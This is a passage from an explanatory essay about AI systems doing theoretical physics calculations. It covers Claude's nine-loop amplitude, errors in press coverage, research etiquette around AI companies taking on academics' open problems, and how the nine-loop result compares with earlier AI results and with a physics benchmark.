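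任 (2026), in *AI加速进入理论物理*, instead distinguishes problems by whether their answers can be checked. Someone can repeat a calculation independently, or run a proof through a checking program such as Lean. Theories of quantum gravity mostly can't be checked, because physicists would need machines far beyond current technology to observe its effects, so an AI could write down many consistent theories and nobody could tell which was right.

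任's distinction is probably the better guide to what AI will do next. A new duality between two known amplitudes would be a new insight in Dixon's sense, but physicists could check it at low loop orders in an afternoon. A theory of quantum gravity might be impossible to judge even if it were no more original.

A commenter on *Not Even Wrong*, the blog of the Columbia University mathematical physicist Peter Woit, is more pessimistic. Responding to Woit's post *HEP-TH and AI*, the commenter suggests that everything we know about matter and spacetime might be the large-scale behaviour of something with very different rules. If so, current physics may contain few hints of those rules, and an AI trained on it might never find them. Human physicists learn from the same papers, so this is nearly as much of a problem for them. The problem did not arise at nine loops, because the papers contained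 what Claude needed.

Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* discusses a use of AI that falls between a recipe and a new principle. Craig, a particle theorist, wrote a manuscript with OpenAI's Astra on lattice gauge theory, which replaces continuous space and time with a grid. As far as Woit knows, Craig had never published on the subject, but he identified an important problem outside his speciality and used AI to supply some of the expertise he lacked. Astra acted as a mathematical collaborator and produced long, rigorous arguments with proofs, while Craig seems to have written other large sections himself. Woit wonders whether more physicists and mathematicians will use AI to work outside their specialities.

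In both cases, a person chose the problem and AI did much of the technical work. But Claude could follow a published method that had worked at every loop order up to eight, so its result shows less about whether AI can supply new arguments.

### What students should learn

Song He's response was mostly about his students. He told 韩 that attention, scientific taste and judgement are what is scarce now. As tools become able to do harder calculations, people's choice of problems and how they interpret the answers matter more.

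In the past, even students who reached the frontier early had to spend much of their energy on tedious calculations. He hopes AI will let students start sooner on understanding the physics and developing their own methods. He encourages his students to use it, but they must be able to explain in their own way which conditions they used, why they did the calculation as they did, how they tested the result, and what it means.

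This requires knowledge of physics and mathematics, so he does not want students to learn less of either. For example, if a student's program leaves one coefficient unknown, as the six-loop calculation did after the multi-Regge limit, the student has to work out which further condition could determine it.

He also thinks of high-loop calculations as a kind of theoretical experiment. Physicists find a relation in simple cases and want to know if it holds in harder ones, or even at every loop order. Von Hippel's group found an example at six loops, where a neat formula that had always worked failed. AI can supply more of these results, but someone still has to decide which relations are worth testing.

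Students may need to do the tedious work to develop judgement. 任 describes calculation as a rite of passage for young physicists, and thinks they have more to fear from AI than the leading physicists who are calm about it. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, does not plan to take on new doctoral students for now.

The experience of He's students, Xiang Li and Jirong Jing, supports both sides. AI helped them with the tedious parts, and they still developed a new method, even though Jing was just starting graduate school. But they developed it while working on the details of an enormous calculation. If they had typed Anthropic's one-sentence prompt instead, they might have got the nine-loop amplitude without thinking about how to use its symmetry.

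Raju's worries come from a test he organised, which Kagan-Kans (2026) describes in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Raju and his colleagues collected 50 research problems with unpublished solutions, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. In September, the best models could solve about 60 percent. By the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra had apparently solved nearly 90 percent. When the researchers showed it the official answers to the rest, it correctly identified errors in several, which brought its score to 49 out of 50. Raju slept badly for a couple of nights. He does not plan a second version, because he thinks AI has "hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do".

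This test is more useful for judging AI's reliability than the nine-loop calculation, because it used 50 problems and counted the failures, whereas Anthropic reported one success on a problem it had picked. But the test's problems were a day's work for an expert, much less than the nine-loop calculation, which several groups had been trying to do. Together, the results show that AI can do short calculations consistently and can sometimes complete a much longer one.

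One of the wrong answers came from Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin. Every day, Karch now gives Astra one of his old papers to check, and it nearly always finds something to comment on. Claude's calculation, by contrast, supported Dixon's old papers.

Juan Maldacena, one of the best-known theorists in the field, told Kagan-Kans that physicists increasingly use AI for calculations "that in the past were maybe too long". Kagan-Kans suggests that theorists might calculate less and return to older, more conceptual ways of working. That is close to what He wants for his students, although Maldacena and Karch learned to do long calculations before they could hand them to AI.

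OpenAI gives Karch a free high-tier subscription, and Anthropic gave Dixon credits and paid von Hippel for his post. The subscription is little reason to doubt Karch, whose main story is about his own mistake. But these arrangements mean that the physicists with the most experience of these models are often ones the companies have chosen to help.

### Should Anthropic have asked first?

Von Hippel asks in 4 gravitons whether it was reckless to post a list of problems for AI companies to solve. In his defence, he says that despite "a few awkward surprises", the companies had until then usually spoken to an academic before tackling a problem, as OpenAI had in March for an amplitudes paper. He also published the list before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

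Von Hippel expected Anthropic to do the same, but the company contacted Dixon only after solving the problem. He feels lucky that Dixon does not seem angry with him, and would have understood if Dixon were. He has since asked Anthropic to talk to one of the scientists involved before it tries anything else on the list.

There are good reasons for that request. If Anthropic had written to a few specialists in August, it might have learned that other people were already close to nine loops. It could then have tried the NMHV amplitude, which had been calculated to fewer loops. It would also have known in advance whether Dixon had two weeks to check the answer.

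Being first matters more to academics than to Anthropic. The company used nine loops as a demonstration and could have chosen another problem the next day, while Jing was beginning a career with it. A research group may spend years developing programs that it expects to lead to several papers, and a company can now publish the most visible of those results first, in less than a month.

On the other hand, nobody owns a scientific problem. Dixon's group and He's group were already competing, and physicists generally accept this. Von Hippel had also publicly invited AI companies to work on the problem. If AI companies had to wait for permission, a group could keep a problem to itself for years without making much progress.

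Asking first could also have spoiled the test. If Dixon had spent August advising Anthropic, it would be very hard to tell how much Claude had done without him. A courtesy rule for companies would not protect academics from everyone else. Since September, anyone with a thousand dollars and enough knowledge of physics has been able to try the same thing with Fable 5.1.

Still, most of these objections are to asking for permission, which Anthropic did not need. It could have asked who else was working on nine loops, without asking how to do it, and still been free to go ahead. The answer would not have helped Claude. Anthropic could also have offered the model to Cranmer and Dixon's group, which by Cranmer's account was short of time and resources. That would have been a different experiment, but probably more useful for physics.

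The harm was small in this case because He's group published its nine-loop symbol before Anthropic announced anything, and soon went on to ten loops and the NMHV class. The next group may be hurt more, especially if a student has spent three years on a single calculation and has nothing else to put in a thesis.

### What the press got wrong

新智元, Alexander Antipov and 张 published their reports within four days of the announcement. They relied mostly on Anthropic's announcement and von Hippel's guest post, and 新智元 also used Dixon's blog, so where the reports agree, they don't really confirm each other. 韩 did more independent reporting through an interview with He.

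The clearest mistake is in the editor's note below 张's article, which gives the age of the eight-loop record as twelve years instead of three years. Twelve years is how long it took to go from three loops to eight, as the article makes clear.

Physicists had added a loop every 2.4 years on average, and going from seven to eight had taken four years. At that pace, they were about due to reach nine loops in 2026, and He's group did. The mistaken claim of twelve years without progress would suggest instead that they had got stuck and needed a machine to go further.

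新智元 also changes Dixon's recent history, saying that he and his team had been struggling helplessly with nine loops since they finished eight. Dixon had not reached nine, but in that time he had helped to train the transformers, found the number sequences with Cai and colleagues, and worked with Zhenjie Li to take a different form factor from six loops to eight.

The same outlet says that Claude broke through the ceiling of theoretical physics with one prompt and $100, although it gives the correct figures a few paragraphs earlier. The $100 paid only for the processors used on the direct route, and running Claude cost far more.

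新智元 also says von Hippel's jaw dropped when he heard the news, but he writes that he was mostly not surprised. It also makes his challenge seem angrier than it was by calling it a provocation. Von Hippel says the title of his post was a joke and the content "less so".

新智元 compares Claude's result to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, to suggest that a machine has mastered something that belonged to human intuition. The comparison does not work very well, because nobody could write down a method for winning at Go, while Claude followed a method that people had written. A professor and two students also got most of the same result in the same month.

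新智元 covers those three people and notes that they published eight days before Anthropic. 张 leaves them out, so readers of that article would think that only Claude had got past eight loops. According to Antipov's headline, Claude solved a problem beyond the previous limit of human calculations. That is correct for the complete function, but He's group had already reached nine loops for the symbol eleven days before the article appeared.

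Headlines have also exaggerated AI's limits. In December, the Russian site InoSMI published *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a translation of a *New York Times* article by Kenneth Chang. The Russian headline refers to a field of knowledge where AI is powerless and only people can work. The title in the page's code is a question: AI has turned mathematics upside down, so is physics next? Chang reasonably argues that physics is different from mathematics, but it is unreasonable to call AI "powerless" there, because two months earlier an AI had calculated an amplitude that no physicist had.

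## Was it AI's first meaningful achievement in theoretical physics?

Ethan Siegel, an astrophysicist who writes for the website Big Think, thought it was. The Turkish newspaper Sabah reported on his article under the headline *Yapay zeka teorik fizikte ilk anlamlı başarısına imza attı* (2026), which repeats his claim. According to the report, a system built on a large language model had completed a calculation that was beyond human ability.

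The claim about human powers is too strong, since Song He's group had also reached nine loops. Sabah is right that Claude did more than imitate existing data, because nobody had published a nine-loop function for it to copy. The newspaper also expects the result to give physicists more precise predictions to compare with experiments, but N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory makes no predictions about real particles.

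Sabah reports that researchers hope loops in quantum electrodynamics (QED) will be next. QED describes light and electrons, so experiments can test it. Its best-known loop calculation gives the strength of the electron's magnetism. Physicists have calculated it to five loops, which involves 12,672 diagrams, and measured it to about 0.13 parts per trillion.

Claude's method would not transfer easily to the electron's magnetic moment. Electrons have mass, which leads to functions more complicated than polylogarithms from four loops onwards. The answer is also a single number, so it has no collinear limit or origin where anyone could check it. A six-loop contribution would also be too small to measure at present. Each loop adds a factor of about 0.0023, so six loops give about 10⁻¹⁶ times some coefficient, while measurements are precise only to about 10⁻¹³.

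### Four standards

Siegel's word "meaningful" was also von Hippel's, who had used it in August on 4 gravitons for solving one of his old field's big problems. Other people use the word for other things, and it helps to separate four of them:

- **A new result:** nobody knew the answer before.
- **Little human guidance:** the AI did most of the work after someone posed the problem.
- **A problem experts already cared about:** they wanted the answer before an AI found it.
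- **A new physical idea:** the AI contributed a concept or principle, and not only an answer.

When a computer multiplies two random 40-digit numbers without guidance, the result is almost certainly new, but nobody wanted it. Experts do care about famous textbook problems, but a model that solves one by itself hasn't found anything new.

At least three earlier results compete with nine loops for the title of "first".

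### Gluons that were not supposed to scatter

In February 2026, four physicists and Kevin Weil, a vice president of OpenAI, published *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. "Tree" means without loops, and "single-minus" means that one gluon has negative helicity and the rest positive. Textbooks teach that these amplitudes are zero.

The textbook argument is mostly counting. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarisation vector, which describes its spin direction. A tree diagram has at most n − 2 vertices, and each vertex supplies at most one momentum. The amplitude is a number, so all these vectors must be multiplied in pairs. There are too few momenta to pair with every polarisation, so at least two polarisations must pair with each other. Physicists have some freedom in how they write the polarisations, and if only one helicity is negative, they can make the product of any two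 polarisations zero.

That last step can fail. For massless particles i and j, the product of the momenta splits into two factors:

2 pᵢ · pⱼ = ⟨ij⟩ [ji]

In ordinary spacetime with real momenta, the two factors have the same size, so they can only vanish together, when the particles are parallel. With complex momenta, or in a space with two time dimensions, one can vanish without the other. The paper covers the case in which every ⟨ij⟩ is zero, called *half-collinear*. The textbook choice of polarisations involves dividing by these quantities, so the proof fails, and the amplitude is nonzero.

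People found this loophole and worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions quickly became very complicated. GPT-5.2 Pro then proposed a formula for any number of gluons, according to Harvard Gazette (2026), and a second OpenAI system, "Super Chat", proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

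Alexandru Lupsasca, one of the physicists, who also works for OpenAI, called it "the first significant discovery" by an AI, seven months before Siegel's article. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, another of the physicists, was more modest about the formula itself, which he expected to interest "the cognoscenti in some sub-field of theoretical physics".

The most detailed criticism came from Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, which pointed out that people had chosen the problem and the half-collinear case, and that GPT-5.2 had simplified their expressions and guessed the general formula. Anthropic considered the model's work useful pattern recognition, but different from knowing what to study. It also thought the paper would have been interesting without the formula, because the main result is that the amplitude isn't zero.

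That division of credit seems right, but guessing a formula can be a major achievement in this field. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed the tree-level MHV amplitude for any number of gluons, after calculating it for six. Two other physicists proved the formula two years later, and physicists in the field still rely on it. GPT-5.2's formula is less important because it describes momenta that no real collision can have. That would be true even if a person had guessed it.

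It is harder to say whether experts already cared about the formula. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys recognised the subject of a four-year doctorate and more than half of the paper's bibliography. So the formula belongs to an established research area, but few people can have been waiting for it, because most thought the answer was zero.

### A cliff at three quarters

Matthew Schwartz's calculation with Claude Opus 4.5, which he described in March, was much closer to experiment. It concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the sprays of particles often produced when an electron and a positron collide. The C-parameter is 0 for two narrow sprays in opposite directions and 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions.

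The simplest collisions with a C-parameter above zero produce a quark, an antiquark and a gluon. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are their energies divided by the energy of one beam, then

C = 6 (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) / (x₁x₂x₃)

C reaches its maximum of 3/4 when the three share the energy equally, so that each x is 2/3. In this approximation, the predicted number of collisions drops abruptly to zero at C = 3/4. Real collisions can have values of C above 3/4 because the quarks can emit more gluons.

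The usual expansion in powers of the strong coupling doesn't smooth out the cliff. Close to C = 3/4, each extra power of the coupling can come with two powers of log |C − 3/4|. At a distance of 0.01, the squared logarithm is about 21. Multiplying it by a coupling of 0.12 gives about 2.5, so the corrections can grow instead of shrinking. *Resummation* fixes this by adding up the largest logarithms from every order, which gives a smooth curve called a Sudakov shoulder.

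Schwartz chose the problem because it was highly technical and he was confident he could do it himself. He knew the physics in principle, but nobody had treated it carefully and completely. The result was new and is useful to people who study these collisions. But it required a great deal of guidance over more than 110 drafts, and the ideas behind resummation were decades old.

If "meaningful" meant connected to something measurable, the C-parameter calculation would clearly be more meaningful than the nine-loop amplitude. Physicists measured the C-parameter at electron-positron colliders in the 1990s, and they can compare those data with an improved theoretical curve.

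### A puzzle from 2014

The strongest earlier candidate concerns jamming, in which a collection of grains becomes so tightly packed that it stops flowing and turns rigid. Giorgio Parisi, who won a Nobel Prize in 2021, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues published a theory of it in 2014. They had noticed a mathematical relationship they couldn't explain. Skuse (2026) reported in July, in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*, that Parisi and Zamponi had explained it with Claude's help.

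Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* reports a ten-year delay and describes the result as important for fundamental physics. This new result, on a problem that leading experts cared about, came two months before Anthropic's announcement.

However, Parisi and Zamponi were working on the problem themselves, with Claude's help. They could recognise a promising step because they had spent years on the theory. Skuse also notes that the solution did not come from a radical new theory.

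### Whose achievement was it?

This is how the four results compare:

| | New result | Little human guidance | Experts already cared | New physical idea from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluon formula, GPT-5.2 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Sudakov shoulder, Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Jamming, Claude | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nine loops, Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

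Only the nine-loop result meets three of the standards in full. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the guidance consisted of a one-sentence prompt and requests for progress reports. Experts also clearly cared about the calculation before Claude did it. Volovich called it a benchmark in June, and von Hippel put it on his list in August.

That timing is a good argument for Siegel's view. It is easy to find reasons why a result matters once you have it, especially if you work for the company that made the model. Lupsasca judged the gluon formula after it was found, and so did Anthropic when it played the formula down. Specialists had committed themselves to the importance of the nine-loop result in advance. That left only the question of whether the answer was correct, and Dixon, who had wanted the record himself, concluded that it was.

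The best argument against him is that physicists learned very little from the result that they did not expect. They already knew its alphabet, its weight and its behaviour in several limits, and Claude found a function that fitted, as they would expect if everything went well. A failure would have been more interesting, because it would have meant one of the bootstrap's assumptions was wrong. The gluon paper, by contrast, showed that an amplitude many physicists had set to zero could be nonzero.

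Someone who cares mainly about physics could therefore reasonably rank the gluon paper higher. But people made that paper's surprising discovery, that there was something to calculate, and GPT-5.2 then supplied the general formula. Song He's students likewise devised the symmetry method, according to 韩, while AI helped with tedious parts.

An unexciting confirmation can still be an achievement. The five-, six- and seven-loop calculations also mostly confirmed what physicists expected, and their colleagues considered the work important enough to publish and build on. It would be strange to hold Claude to a higher standard for the same sort of calculation.

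The jamming result casts more doubt on the word "first". Solving a ten-year-old puzzle that had defeated a Nobel laureate could well count as meaningful by von Hippel's August standard. His post dismissed the AI results in amplitudes up to then as "student-level", but that judgment doesn't cover jamming, which belongs to a different field.

Given the jamming result, Siegel's description can be right only if "AI's achievement" means one in which AI did most of the work. That definition excludes the jamming result, which Parisi and Zamponi obtained with help from AI, but includes the nine-loop amplitude, which AI obtained with help from people. The definition seems fair, since we would divide credit between a professor and a student the same way. Without it, AI's first meaningful achievement in theoretical physics came at least two months before the nine-loop amplitude.

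A more careful claim would be that the nine-loop amplitude was the first problem in theoretical physics that specialists had publicly set as a test for AI and that an AI then solved largely by itself. Even this could be wrong, since nobody keeps a complete list of such tests.

### Was nine loops a fluke?

One success can't show how often Claude would succeed on problems of this difficulty. If it could solve only one in forty, Anthropic would still have had a 2.5 percent chance of picking one it could solve on the first try, and a better chance if it tried several and announced the best result.

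TheoPhysEval, Suvrat Raju's test of 50 unpublished problems, gives a much better estimate for shorter calculations. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, so by the same 2.5 percent standard, its success rate on problems of this kind should be at least 89 percent. Kagan-Kans reports that each correct answer took a single human prompt and cost less than $3 on average. The whole test therefore cost less than about $150, for work that would take leading physicists about 50 days.

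The test began with a problem Raju had solved but never published, so no model could have memorised the answer. In the spring, a leading model got it wrong at first but solved it after a few hints. Raju then spent about half a year collecting more problems, and had to make them harder with each new generation of models, according to 任. Some contributors gave up a possible publication, and others did what Raju called "a small research project just for us".

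TheoPhysEval is strong evidence that Astra needed little human guidance, but weak evidence on most of the other three standards. The contributors usually knew the answers already, so Astra's results were new mainly where it corrected their answers. The problems were real but minor. The only problem Astra missed was a kind of brain-teaser that required some ingenuity and slightly bending the rules. One question is far too little evidence to conclude that AI lacks ingenuity.

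The score also doesn't guarantee success on longer projects. If a calculation has thirty steps, each as hard as one of these problems, and a model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, it will get all thirty right only about 55 percent of the time. To do better, it has to detect its own mistakes, which the bootstrap makes unusually easy. AI may therefore have been especially likely to succeed at the nine-loop calculation, despite its length.

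Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming useful for different kinds of long calculations. According to Kagan-Kans, a Turkish physicist reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. The result wasn't new, and the thesis may have been in Claude's training data. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers.

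The integrals that Schwartz has since solved with Claude are, like the jamming result, an expert's work with AI assistance. They may eventually matter more than the nine-loop amplitude, because a method for solving integrals is also useful outside N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory.

Submissions in high-energy theory also grew by about 30 percent in the first ten months of 2026, whereas 任 notes that annual growth had never exceeded 8 percent in the previous twenty years. Most of these papers presumably contain something new, so novelty alone is becoming a rather weak reason to call an AI result meaningful.

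### Half of Yang–Mills

OpenAI has since proved that the quantum version of ordinary Yang–Mills theory, the less symmetric relative of the theory in Claude's calculation, exists as a precise mathematical object. This is the first half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, which also requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

The proof is 1,147 pages long and passed review, but physicists had always assumed that the theory exists. In *数学已被 AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, Steed (2026) reports that they see the proof as a firmer foundation for that belief. According to 任, critics called the result overstated. Mathematicians had wanted the proof for decades, so it easily passes the test of whether experts care. As physics, it has the same weakness as the nine-loop result, because only a proof that the theory didn't exist would have surprised physicists.

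Von Hippel writes on the blog 4 gravitons that Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, were using AI on the same problem when OpenAI got there first. He thinks AI makes famous problems more tempting because people no longer have to spend a career becoming the right kind of expert before trying them. If he is right, there will soon be many more candidates for AI's firsts.

### A proposal nobody can test

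None of these results contains a new physical idea. Two months after Siegel's article, Steed wrote that AI had still not made a generally recognised major discovery in physics, and estimated that physics was six to twelve months behind mathematics. This doesn't contradict Siegel, because a result can be meaningful without being major.

A recent proposal for quantum gravity at least aims at the missing standard. Its developers say they worked it out with GPT-6 Astra, but Steed points out that no experiment or proof-checking program can establish whether it describes nature. A program can check that the mathematics follows from the assumptions, but physicists disagree about the assumptions.

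Experiments can't easily help, because quantum gravity is so weak. Its effects typically grow with the square of the ratio of the collision energy to the Planck energy, which is about 10¹⁹ times the energy in a proton's mass. At the Large Hadron Collider, the squared ratio is about 10⁻³⁰, so any effect would be too small for a detector to measure among all the ordinary collisions.

A proposed theory of quantum gravity has to pass some theoretical tests. For example, it should reproduce Einstein's gravity at large distances and give a black hole an entropy of a quarter of its surface area in Planck units. Failing either test would be a serious problem. But string theory and loop quantum gravity describe space in very different ways, and both can obtain this entropy for at least some black holes, so passing these tests is not enough to show that a theory is right.

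Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objects to the idea that quantum gravity is simply the next problem for AI to solve after the famous mathematical ones. The comparison with nine loops supports that objection. Dixon could check Claude's amplitude in two weeks because physicists had already agreed on what a correct answer would look like, which they have yet to do for quantum gravity.
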